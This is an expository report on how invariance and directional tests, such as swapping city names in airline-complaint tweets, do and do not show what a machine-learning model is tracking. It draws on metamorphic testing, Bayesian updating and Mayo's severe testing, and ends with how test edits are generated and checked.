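# Invariance tests as evidence of what a model is tracking

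## What an invariance test is

An invariance test changes something in a machine-learning model's input that should not affect the right answer and checks whether the output stays the same. Developers and auditors run such tests on image classifiers, medical models and language models, usually because they want to know what a model's answers depend on, not just how often they are right.

An airline might run customers' tweets through a sentiment model that labels each one positive, negative or neutral. If a customer writes that a flight to Denver left four hours late and nobody apologised, a tester can change "Denver" to "Dallas" and run the model again. The city doesn't affect how the customer feels, so the label should still be "negative". Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on real airline tweets, with swaps such as "San Jose" to "Denver" and "Cuba" to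 "Canada". They counted a failure when the model's label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. Failure rates ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the model.

### Terms

The *target variable* is the property of the input that the model should base its output on, which here is the feeling the customer expresses. A *cue* is any other property that correlates with the target in the data and that a model could use instead. Suppose storms closed Denver's airport for much of the winter in which the airline collected its training tweets. Most tweets that mention Denver will then be complaints, and a model can reduce its training error by treating the word "Denver" as a sign of negative feeling. Denver is then a *spurious cue*, because its link with the right answer can break when circumstances change, as it will in spring.

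Researchers do not all use "spurious" in this sense. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use it for correlations that they do not expect to hold in the future as they did in the past, which is close to the definition above. But *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) documents another common usage, in which a correlation is spurious if the model uses features that its developers consider irrelevant. By that standard, Denver would be spurious even if the storms never stopped. The definition above is more useful for testing because it refers to a failure that someone could observe.

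In an *invariance test*, the tester changes an input in a way that should not alter the right answer and checks that the output stays the same. In a *directional test*, the change should alter the answer, and the tester checks that the output moves in the expected direction. For example, if the tester rewrites the complaint so that the customer praises the crew and thanks the airline, the label should turn positive.

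A model is *tracking* the target variable, over a stated range of inputs, if its output depends on the input only through the target and changes when the target does. Write f(x) for the model's label on tweet x, and s(x) for the sentiment the customer actually expresses. Tracking requires two things of every pair of tweets x and x′ in the range:

- if s(x) = s(x′), then f(x) = f(x′);
- if s(x) ≠ s(x′), then f(x) ≠ f(x′).

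An invariance test samples pairs that fall under the first condition, and a directional test samples pairs that fall under the second. The stated range matters because a model might track sentiment in plainly worded tweets but not in sarcastic ones. A model can also track sentiment without labeling it correctly. If it consistently swapped "positive" and "negative", it would still meet both conditions, so a directional test has to check which way the output changed as well as whether it changed.

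### Three claims from one pass

A tester who swaps Denver for Dallas and gets "negative" both times might report any of the following:

- the model is stable under this edit;
- the model ignores the city;
- the model relies on the customer's sentiment.

When a model passes, the tester has observed roughly that its output is stable under the edit, though this depends on the scoring. Under the rule that Ribeiro and colleagues used, a model passes if its label stays the same, even if the swap lowers its probability for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.75.

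Saying that the model ignores the city is a larger claim, because a swap usually changes only one of the ways a text conveys an attribute. In the tweet where Ribeiro and colleagues replaced San Jose with Denver, the customer had also written "#nerdbird", a nickname for flights between technology hubs such as San Jose and Austin. The edit left the hashtag in place, so a model could still have reacted to San Jose. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that an attribute such as a patient's gender has many possible wordings, and that any single edit changes one wording along with incidental features of the text. They are concerned about testers who see a change and blame the attribute, but the same reasoning limits what a tester can conclude from seeing no change, since the other wordings remain untested.

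This report examines the inference from passing a city-swap test to relying on sentiment. A model can pass without relying on sentiment. For example, a model that labels every tweet "negative" passes every city swap, and so does one that reacts only to the words "late" and "hours". If angry tweets tend to be longer than grateful ones, a model that only counts characters will do reasonably well on ordinary data. It will also pass a test that swaps "Denver" and "Dallas", because both names have six letters.

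Careful writers do make qualified versions of this inference. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property only if it tracks that property without memorizing its training data. To test for memorization, Freeborn considers a family of changes that vary irrelevant features while preserving whatever determines the property, and requires the system's prediction to stay approximately the same under all of them. Freeborn treats this stability as a *necessary* condition and separately requires accurate predictions. But Freeborn also argues that a system that stays stable across the family has "likely" found a compact description of the real regularity, and that a wider family indicates a higher degree of understanding.

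How well the test justifies that "likely" depends on the family. The character-counting model passes if the family contains only swaps between city names of equal length, but fails if it includes a paraphrase that shortens the complaint. A model that reacts to the word "late" passes unless some variant uses "delayed" instead. Freeborn concedes that what counts as preserving the relevant structure depends on the tester's interests, and that a network can find compact descriptions of the wrong thing, such as image texture or background.

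Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about logical reasoning in *LGMT*. They rewrite a premise such as "All birds can fly" as the equivalent "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird" and check whether a language model gives the same verdict on the conclusion. They argue that random guessing is much less likely to produce consistent answers across such rewrites than a correct answer to a single question. This is true only when there are several rewrites. A model that guesses independently among three answers has a one-in-three chance of getting a question right, and the same chance of giving matching answers to the original and one rewrite. With four rewrites, the chance that all of them match the original answer falls to 1 in 81. Guessing is the easiest alternative explanation to rule out, but adding rewrites cannot rule out a model that always answers "true", because its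 answers always match.

### Why accuracy on held-out data cannot settle the matter

A model can score well on examples it has never seen without having learned the right thing. Developers normally train a model on one part of a dataset and measure its accuracy on another part, the held-out data. Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a cue that worked in one works in the other. The model that treats "Denver" as a bad sign will do well on held-out tweets from the same stormy winter.

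Arjovsky and colleagues give the standard illustration, an imagined network that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can succeed by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Held-out photographs from the same collection have the same pattern of backgrounds, so the network will score well on them whether it has learned about animals or scenery. The difference shows only in photographs that break the pattern, such as one of a cow on a sandy beach.

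The cow example is a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports real cases like it. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a picture of cows on a beach, its top labels included "water" and "seashore" and no cow. Beery and colleagues then trained a classifier on photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals set off by moving past. The training photographs came from ten locations on even-numbered days. The classifier got 19% wrong on photographs that the same cameras took on odd-numbered days, and 41% wrong at nine new locations in the same region. These figures show how far a held-out score from familiar places can overstate performance elsewhere. They do not show that background alone was to blame, because a new location also brings different lighting and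 sometimes a different type of camera. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones.

Even in a very simple task, several rules can work equally well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy dataset of stars and moons in which a classifier can solve the held-out test using the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or the object's location. People typically classify by shape, but a standard fully connected network trained on these pictures learned to use location.

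D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why this happens so often. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out performance. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (the number that sets the starting point of training), may then determine which model the developer gets. In their experiments, models that differed only in such choices scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that probed specific weaknesses.

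D'Amour and colleagues separate this from cases in which using the cue improves held-out accuracy. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect information that is not visible in the image, so a model that uses them can beat one that looks only at the skin. But it will fail in a clinic where no doctor has examined the patient yet. More held-out data would make things worse, since it would only confirm that the ink is useful. To detect both kinds of problem, D'Amour and colleagues recommend tests designed around the behavior a developer needs, including "contrastive evaluations", which compare a model's outputs on modified versions of the same input. Invariance tests are a type of contrastive evaluation.

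Current large language models still have this problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They deleted every noun from the test items, which makes many items difficult or impossible for a person to judge. On MNLI, a widely used benchmark, every model that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance performance. On ANLI, whose items people wrote to fool strong models, the same models kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on MNLI and ANLI, although this result rests on 400 items per task.

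The models might have memorized MNLI, which is old and easy to find online, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis assembled 368 new items that none of the eight models could have seen. Most of them pair a recent sentence from Wikipedia with a second sentence written by one of two other language models, and volunteers checked the labels. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its familiar cues, such as negation words that tend to signal a contradiction. This is good evidence that a model can get a large part of its MNLI score from cues alone. It is weaker evidence about how the models handle intact sentences, because a model might use the nouns when they are there and fall back on cues only when the nouns are missing.

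### Origins in software testing

Invariance tests descend from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed for ordinary software in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). Testing normally requires an "oracle", some way to tell whether an output is correct, and often there is none. For example, it is hard to check that a route through a large network is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so a tester can swap the endpoints and compare the results. Another example is a faulty program for solving linear equations. It correctly solves a small system of three equations, so substituting the solution back into them reveals no error. But when the tester swaps two of the equations, which cannot affect the solution, the program reports that no solution exists.

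Metamorphic testing was meant to find faults. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines a metamorphic relation as a *necessary* condition that related inputs and outputs must satisfy if the system is correct. Breaking the relation therefore indicates a fault, but satisfying it does not establish correctness. A route-finder that returned "7 km" for every journey would pass the endpoint swap every time. The idea has since spread widely in language processing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such relations, 32 of them for sentiment analysis. By far the most common expectation is that the output stays the same.

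Ribeiro and colleagues brought the approach to language models with CheckList, a method and software tool that prompts testers to examine each capability, such as handling negation or names, with three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples with known answers, aimed at one behavior. "I didn't love the food" should come out negative.
- An **invariance test** applies a change that preserves the right label and expects the prediction to stay the same, as with the city swap.
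- A **directional expectation test** applies a change with a known expected effect. After the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, its sentiment should not become more positive.

Only the minimum functionality test needs labelled examples. The other two compare a model's predictions with each other, so testers can run them on unlabelled text. The directional example is looser than the definition of a directional test given earlier, because a model whose prediction did not change in response to "You are lame." would pass it. Ribeiro and colleagues were cautious about passes in general. They concluded only that the commercial sentiment models were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests" when the models correctly classified sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral.

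## What a pass rules out and what it leaves open

If a model passes every version of an invariance test, its output cannot depend on the information that the edits change. The model can still use the remaining information in any way, or ignore it. A short theorem in statistics states this precisely.

### The form of an invariant function

Suppose a tester has a set of edits that should not matter, such as replacing one city's name with another. Suppose also that a model f gives the same output before and after every edit, for every input in the stated range. Call two inputs *linked* if some sequence of edits leads from one to the other. The inputs then fall into groups of linked inputs. "My flight to Denver left four hours late" is in the same group as the Dallas and Boston versions of that sentence, while "Thanks to the crew on my Denver flight" is in another group. Let M(x) be the name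 of the group that contains x. Then there is a function h such that

f(x) = h(M(x)) for every x in the range.

To see why, suppose the Denver and Dallas versions get the same output, and so do the Dallas and Boston versions. Then all three get the same output. Each group therefore has a single output, so we can define h(m) as the output for group m. Conversely, for any function h, a model of the form h(M(x)) passes every test built from these edits, because an edit never moves an input out of its group.

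Lehmann and Romano, in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, prove the theorem for reversible transformations. They call the groups *orbits* and M a *maximal invariant*. In one of their examples, the transformation adds the same constant to every measurement, as a thermometer would if it read two degrees too high all day. A function that ignores this constant can depend only on the differences between the measurements, but it might use all the differences or just the largest. Lehmann and Romano use invariance to narrow down a set of statistical procedures, but need another criterion, statistical power, to choose among those that remain.

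Many text edits can't be reversed. For example, once a tester deletes a hashtag, nobody can tell from the remaining text what it was. The argument still works, because it only requires the model's outputs for the original and edited text to be equal.

The function h can discard more information than the edits do. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) notes that an invariant function may take the same value on different orbits. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) points out that a network that ignores the order of a list may also reduce the list to its sum or its maximum. For example, if shuffling a restaurant's reviews never changes the rating a model gives based on them, the model might be averaging all the reviews or using only the best one.

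In the extreme case, h gives the same output for every group, which is why a model that labels every tweet "negative" passes every invariance test. Adding edits can link more inputs, which leaves fewer groups and fewer possible functions h, but constant functions always remain possible. If the edits link all the inputs, only constant functions remain. In Lehmann and Romano's example, this happens when there is just one measurement, because there are no differences between measurements to use.

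*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, and suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. For a set of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. But Lopez-Paz warns of a similar problem, that with too many perspectives the common part may be vacuous.

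Lopez-Paz also quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that once someone has isolated the relevant parameters of a problem, the solution must be a function of those parameters alone. For the airline tweets, the relevant parameter is the customer's opinion. A function that gives the same output for every tweet also meets this condition, because it depends on nothing besides the opinion and the condition does not require the output to change when the opinion does.

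### Five models and eight kinds of tweet

A small example shows how much a pass leaves open. Describe each tweet by three yes-or-no attributes:

- V is whether the customer's opinion is favorable, which is the target variable;
- C is whether the tweet contains a positive adjective, such as "great";
- N is whether the city is Dallas rather than Denver.

V and C usually agree, but "Great, another four hours in Denver" contains the adjective without expressing a favorable opinion, and "The crew got us to Dallas an hour ahead of schedule" is favorable even though the adjective never appears.

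The three attributes give eight kinds of tweet. If a model labels each kind either positive or negative, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. City swaps link the eight kinds into four groups, one for each combination of V and C, and a model passes all the swaps only if it gives a single label to each group. Only 2⁴ = 16 models do this, so a pass rules out the other 240. Only two of the 16 track the customer's opinion, one by outputting V and the other by outputting its opposite. Two more give every tweet the same label, two depend only on the adjective, and ten depend on both the opinion and the adjective.

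Suppose the tester has five models in mind:

- the *opinion model* outputs V;
- the *adjective model* outputs C;
- the *constant model* always outputs "negative";
- the *city model* outputs N, so it labels Dallas tweets positive and Denver tweets negative;
- the *mixed model* outputs V XOR N, which is positive when exactly one of V and N is true. It labels Denver tweets correctly and Dallas tweets incorrectly.

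The tester can run four tests. Test (a) changes the city, and the label should stay the same. Test (b) changes the opinion and the adjective together, for example by rewriting a complaint as praise, and the label should change. Test (c) changes only the opinion, for example from "The crew was great" to "The crew was anything but great", and the label should change. Test (d) changes only the adjective, for example from "The crew was great" to "I loved the crew", and the label should stay the same.

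| Model | Starting probability | (a) City | (b) Opinion and adjective | (c) Opinion only | (d) Adjective only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion (V) | 0.3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Adjective (C) | 0.3 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Constant | 0.1 | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| City (N) | 0.2 | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Mixed (V XOR N) | 0.1 | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| *Probability of V after a pass* | | *0.43* | *0.43* | *0.75* | *0.43* |

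In the table, any change of label counts as a pass on (b) and (c). If the tester also checks the direction of the change, the mixed model fails both tests on Dallas tweets.

A tester who runs only the city swap (a) and the complete rewrite (b) cannot tell the opinion model from the adjective model. Four of the 256 models pass both tests: V, C and their opposites. Adding either (c) or (d) leaves only V and its opposite, and checking the direction of the change then rules out the opposite.

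Part of the difficulty is that a label contains so little information. Lopez-Paz points out that a language model's written reasoning can reveal more about how it reached an answer. For example, a model might write that it cannot identify a bird but will call it a waterbird because it can see water, which identifies water as the cue. This helps only if the reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

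### How much a pass is worth

The starting probabilities in the table are invented, but they show how a tester should update. By Bayes' rule, each model's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its chance of passing. A pass on the city swap eliminates the city model and the mixed model. The remaining three had a combined probability of 0.7, so the opinion model's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

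The pass is therefore some evidence that the model tracks opinion. But the probability of the adjective model also rises from 0.30 to 0.43, and that of the constant model rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The opinion and adjective models were equally likely before the test and still are, and more city swaps would not change that.

The opinion model becomes more probable only because the test eliminated other models that the tester considered plausible. If the city and mixed models had started with a combined probability of 0.02 instead of 0.3, the same pass would have raised an opinion model only from 0.30 to 0.31. A tester therefore learns little by checking a cue that the model was unlikely to use.

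For any rival model R, the general rule is

P(V | pass) / P(R | pass) = [P(V) / P(R)] × [P(pass | V) / P(pass | R)].

If the opinion model is certain to pass, the last factor is 1 divided by the rival's chance of passing. The factor is 1 for a rival that is certain to pass, 2 for one with a one-in-two chance, and 10 for one with a one-in-ten chance. So a pass favors the target over a rival only to the extent that the rival was likely to fail.

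An invariance test's ability to rule out a rival explanation depends on the inputs as well as the edit. Suppose a sentiment model has a slight bias against Denver. A furious customer's tweet will be labeled "negative" whichever city it names, because the rest of the tweet outweighs the city. Swapping the city is more likely to change the label of a lukewarm tweet, so a pass on lukewarm tweets is better evidence against the bias.

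### Severe testing

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built an account of evidence around this idea. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and it would have been unlikely to pass the test so well if it were false. A hypothesis that meets both requirements has passed a *severe* test.

A model that relies on the customer's opinion would pass the city swap, but so would one that relies on adjectives or always gives the same answer, so the swap is not a severe test of whether the model relies on opinion. It is a severe test of the narrower claim that the model's label does not depend on whether a tweet says "Denver" or "Dallas", provided the tester has tried enough varied tweets, because a model that used the city would probably have failed on at least one of them.

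Mayo argues in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) that it is a mistake to call a test severe in itself. Severity depends on the claim and the data as well as the test, but not on whether the claim is true. If a tester concludes from city swaps alone that a model tracks opinion, the evidence is inadequate even if the conclusion is true.

Severity also depends on how the tester arrived at the reported result. Mayo gives the example of a drug company whose trial shows no benefit, and whose chief executive has analysts search through subgroups until one appears to benefit. A tester could similarly run several sets of invariance tests and report only the best. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of failing each city swap. It has a 34% chance of passing all three swaps in a set, but an 88% chance of passing at least one of five such sets.

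Mayo criticizes methods that compare only two hypotheses, specifically the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers defend such comparisons. In their example, a single white swan is a stringent test of "90% of swans are white" when the alternative is "all swans are black". Mayo replies that the white swan refutes the alternative but does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% of swans are white. Likewise, a pass on the city swap decisively favors the opinion model over the city model but does nothing to rule out the adjective model.

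The two sides would agree about the adjective model if the tester had listed it. A Bayesian would find that the city swap leaves the odds between the opinion and adjective models unchanged, and Mayo would say that the test was not severe. But the tester can also miss a model that nobody has listed. In the table, only the opinion model passes both (a) and (c). An unlisted model that outputs V XOR C would also pass both, since it ignores the city and its label changes whenever the opinion alone changes. A tester who trusts the table would therefore wrongly conclude that only the opinion model is left.

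Mayo says this objection applies to Bayes factor tests and not to Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian can reserve some probability for unlisted models, but must then guess how often they would pass. If the tester reserves 0.2 and scales down the other starting probabilities to match, the opinion model's starting probability is 0.24. If every unlisted model would pass the city swap, a pass raises that probability to only 0.32.

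### What a failure shows

One reliable failure shows that a model's output depends on something the edit changed. If f(x) and f(x′) differ for two linked inputs, no function h can satisfy f(x) = h(M(x)), because h would need to give two different outputs for the same group. A pass on a single pair shows only that the outputs match for that pair.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend severe tests for language models, but one of their formulations blurs the difference between what a failure shows and what a pass shows. They begin with Mayo's idea that a false hypothesis should almost certainly fail a severe test. They then describe a severe test for a capability as one in which the absence of the expected behavior almost certainly shows that the capability is missing, at least in that context. This description covers only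 failures, although severity concerns what a pass shows. The city swap fits it because a model that changes its label is not tracking opinion, but the constant model, which isn't tracking opinion either, passes every time.

Failing a city swap shows that a model is not tracking opinion alone, but not that it ignores opinion. The mixed model, for example, fails every city swap even though its output depends on the customer's opinion in every tweet. Yang and colleagues also warned that a failure does not show which part of the edit mattered.

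The failure must also be reliable, since many language models choose their answers partly at random. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* extends the theorem to this case. If the edits also leave the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, an invariant random output has the form

Y = f(η, M(X)),

where η is random noise that does not depend on the input. Invariance now means that the edit leaves the probability of each answer unchanged, and two individual answers can still differ. For example, if a model answers "negative" 90% of the time and "positive" 10% of the time for both versions of a tweet, the two answers will disagree in 18% of pairs even though the city has no effect. Mayo notes that falsification is nearly always statistical, and this is a case in point. A tester has to compare the disagreement after an edit with the disagreement that occurs anyway.

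### From the edits tested to the edits untested

The theorem assumes that a model passes for every edit and every input in the range, but a real test samples only some of them. Suppose a tester swaps only Denver with Dallas and Boston with Miami. A model that treats the western pair differently from the eastern pair will pass both swaps. Swapping Dallas with Boston would link the two pairs and expose the difference. A tester can link 50 cities with 49 well-chosen swaps per tweet instead of trying all 1,225 pairs.

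This shortcut works only if a pass means that the outputs are equal. It can give the wrong answer under the scoring rule of Ribeiro and colleagues, which allows the label to change if the probability moves by 0.1 or less. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives "negative" a probability of 0.56 for Denver, 0.48 for Dallas and 0.40 for Boston. Replacing Denver with Dallas changes the label but moves the probability by only 0.08, so the model passes. Replacing Dallas with Boston keeps the label the same, so the model passes again. But replacing Denver with Boston changes the label and moves the probability by 0.16, so the model fails. Under this rule, passes on the first two pairs don't guarantee a pass on the third.

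Testing a model on a random sample of swaps gives statistical evidence about how it handles others of the same kind. If a model failed 1% of such swaps, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so passing all 300 is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1% for tweets and cities like those in the sample. If the sample contained no sarcastic tweets, the result is little evidence of how the model handles them.

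A model can pass an exhaustive test on one range of inputs and still fail outside that range. Lopez-Paz describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learns to add pairs of three-digit binary numbers without error but may fail on four-digit numbers. There are at most 64 pairs of three-digit numbers, so a tester could check in every case whether swapping the two numbers changes the answer. A model that had memorized all 64 sums would pass without having any method for adding longer numbers. Friedman and Duede likewise caution that a language model's behavior in one context may not carry over to another, and accept that research will progress more slowly as a result.

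Testers can take this doubt too far. For any finite test, someone can imagine a model that matches the opinion model on every tweet tested and differs everywhere else. If testers had to rule out every such model, no test could support any conclusion. They can reasonably focus on rivals that training is likely to produce. Memorization is one, since Lopez-Paz hypothesizes that networks often learn a simple pattern that fits most of the training examples and memorize the exceptions. The adjective model is another, because customers who praise an airline tend to use positive adjectives.

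## Choosing a change that is truly irrelevant

Every invariance test assumes that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. The tester supplies this premise, and the model's output cannot confirm it. Cho and colleagues write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

R_in(x, x′) ⇒ R_out(f(x), f(x′)).

Here R_in is a relation between two inputs, such as "x′ is a paraphrase of x", and R_out is the relation that should then hold between the outputs, such as "the labels are equal". If x′ is not a paraphrase of x, the implication does not constrain the outputs, so a changed label is not evidence of a fault.

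The city swap is valid only if the city doesn't affect how a customer feels. That is true for most complaints about late flights, but not for "Stranded in Honolulu for two extra days, poor me." If Cleveland replaces Honolulu, the joke becomes a complaint, and a good sentiment model should change its label.

### Admissible transformations

Philosophers of science have the same problem. Lopez-Paz takes it from Robert Nozick, whose book *Invariances* (2001) defines an objective fact as one that stays the same under all "admissible" transformations. In special relativity, for example, observers in relative motion can measure different lengths for the same train but agree on the space-time interval between two events, so the interval is objective by Nozick's definition and the length is not.

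The definition is incomplete until someone specifies which transformations are admissible, and Nozick argues that nobody can know this in advance. Scientists start with the invariances they already notice, use them to identify facts, and revise both as they learn more. Physicists once treated distance and duration as separately invariant, but relativity showed that only the spacetime interval, which combines them, is invariant.

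When a model unexpectedly fails an invariance test, it may be using something it shouldn't, or the edit may have changed something that matters. Both possibilities are worth checking, but a tester who is free to reclassify an edit after seeing the result can explain away any failure. The tester therefore has to decide whether an edit is irrelevant from knowledge of the task, not from the model's answers.

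James Woodward says in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that calling a relation invariant is incomplete unless we say under which changes. A relation can be stable under some changes and break under others, and it may hold only approximately. "The model is invariant to location" doesn't specify which locations were swapped or in what kind of text. Someone else could check the more specific claim that the label stays the same when we swap one large American city for another in English complaints about delays.

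Lopez-Paz suggests ranking invariances by the sets of transformations they cover. A model stable under both city swaps and paraphrases ranks above one stable under city swaps alone. But if one model is stable only under city swaps and another only under paraphrases, neither ranks above the other, and a single "robustness score" would hide this.

### Invariance as a mark of truth

Lopez-Paz prefers invariance to probability as a guide to truth because language models learn to produce likely text, whether or not it is true. Unlikely things happen every day, and a model would learn to produce "The capital of France is Berlin" if its training text repeated that sentence often enough. A person would want to hear the claim from newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias, and would reject it if one large source asserted it and all the others disagreed.

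Lopez-Paz suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives. The model can propose the perspectives itself and keep only what its answers share. If they share nothing, it should decline to answer. Self-consistency, an older technique, instead repeats the same prompt and takes the majority answer. Lopez-Paz gives no experimental results for the proposal and concedes that the evidence for invariant risk minimization, an earlier training method based on the same principle, was limited.

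The proposal has trouble with errors that every perspective shares. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and did not suspect the bacterium that turned out to be a major cause. A language model trained only on text written before 1980 might recommend different treatments when answering as a gastroenterologist, a surgeon and a psychiatrist, but it would probably give the same account of the cause each time. The procedure would discard the treatments but keep the mistaken cause, because all three answers share it.

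Agreement is strong evidence only when the sources make their errors independently. Suppose each of five perspectives gives a wrong answer to 20% of questions. If the errors are independent, all five will be wrong on only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of questions. If the errors all come from the same training text, all five will be wrong on the same 20%.

Lopez-Paz acknowledges that testing one model in different contexts can expose answers that depend on how the question was framed, but not errors that run through the whole training corpus. For those errors, Lopez-Paz recommends consulting other models, retrieving documents, or running experiments. In the ulcer example, other models and documents from the same period would have repeated the error, so only an experiment would have helped. The Berlin example is persuasive because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias have partly separate ways of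 finding out the capital of France.

The procedure can also discard true answers. "Drivers keep left" is correct in London but not in Paris, so a user who varied the country and kept only what the answers shared would lose a correct answer to a question about London. Here too, someone has to decide which changes are admissible before treating agreement as evidence.

### Ways of making edits

The premise is easiest to inspect when the tester writes the sentences. A template such as "The crew on my flight to [city] was [adjective]" has slots that the tester fills from lists, and a quick reading shows what each slot can affect. But template sentences resemble one another, a weakness that *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) criticizes in CheckList, the testing tool of Ribeiro and colleagues.

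Using a word list to swap words in real text gives more variety, but the tester may never read the results. A program that replaces "Denver" with "Dallas" will turn "stuck in Denver instead of home in Dallas" into "stuck in Dallas instead of home in Dallas".

A language model can make edits that are too complicated for a word list, but it needs careful instructions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, prompts a language model to reverse the gender in a medical case. The model must swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male", forum shorthand such as "28F", and nouns such as "mother" and "father", and leave all other medical content exactly as written. Applied literally, these rules would turn a woman whose mother had ovarian cancer into a man whose father had ovarian cancer, which changes the family history as well as the patient.

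Cho and colleagues measured how often such problems produce false alarms. They made some edits with ordinary code and others with a language model, then read 967 of the resulting test failures. Of these, 62% were genuine, and faulty edits were the most common cause of the rest. In one case, an edit meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?"

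Repeating a test does not reveal a faulty edit. When Cho and colleagues ran failing tests ten times, 46% of the failures caused by faulty edits recurred every time, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. This makes sense because every run uses the same faulty edit.

An edit can also be harmless for one kind of output and not for another. Cho and colleagues point out that changing "The movie was great" to "The movie was superb" may raise a sentiment score. The same edit should not change a label that can only be "positive" or "negative".

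With free-text answers, the tester needs a rule for deciding whether two outputs are the same. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a similarity score used as that rule effectively becomes part of the test. In the question-answering tests of Cho and colleagues, 31% of false alarms arose because the score did not match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown.

Cho and colleagues checked only failures, but a bad edit can also make a pass uninformative. If a language model asked for a paraphrase returns the original sentence almost unchanged, the model under test will probably pass simply because its input is nearly the same.

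### Checking the edits

Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make 17 kinds of change, including spelling mistakes, casual style and negation, and discarded edits that altered more characters than expected. For classification tasks, paid annotators then checked the edits in two rounds.

In the first round, annotators judged whether each edit made the intended change and still read fluently. They accepted 93% of the changes to casual style but only 50% of those that replaced a simple word with one formed from a prefix or suffix. They also disagreed often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.14 to 0.53. Otmakhova and colleagues argue that this measure does not suit their design well, and they put more weight on the share of annotators who chose the majority answer.

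In the second round, annotators checked directly whether the edit had changed the correct label. They labeled the edited text without seeing the original label, and could mark the answer as neutral or unclear. Adding a negation changed the label in 53% of the sentiment examples they relabeled. In a task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, negation changed the answer in 49% of examples, and swapping the subject and object changed it in 82%. The type of edit therefore doesn't determine whether it is irrelevant, so someone has to check each example.

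The annotation was expensive, costing 7,233 euros for about 100 edited examples per kind of change in each of four tasks. For two other tasks, Otmakhova and colleagues skipped the first round and checked the answers themselves.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, automated the checks instead. Starting from 100 school mathematics problems, Golsefid had a language model generate six families of edits that should preserve the answer, such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant sentences. A seventh family made the problems unanswerable on purpose. Golsefid admitted an edited problem only if it passed several checks:

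- For the six answer-preserving families, the original numbers and the correct answer had to stay the same.
- For four of those families, a language model had to find that the new text entailed the original.
- For most families, another language-model check had to confirm the intended effect, for example that a paraphrase preserved the meaning or that an added sentence was irrelevant.

Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed. Golsefid also measured how much each edit changed the text and graded the edit by that measurement rather than by the severity requested, so a slight paraphrase would not count as a drastic one.

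None of these checks is sufficient alone. An edit can preserve every number and still change the answer. In an example from Otmakhova and colleagues, a class has 12 boys and 12 girls, and one-third of the girls and one-fourth of the boys are on a varsity team. The question is how many students are *not* on one, and the answer is 17. If the problem is edited to say that one-third of the girls and one-fourth of the boys are *not* on a team, the answer becomes 7.

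An entailment check should catch that edit, because the new text contradicts the old one, but it can miss an addition. "Sam bought five apples and ate two" entails "Sam bought five apples", yet the added words change how many apples Sam has left. The number check or the language model judge has to catch this. Golsefid acknowledges that the automated judges may make systematic errors, and recommends comparing a sample of their decisions with human annotations.

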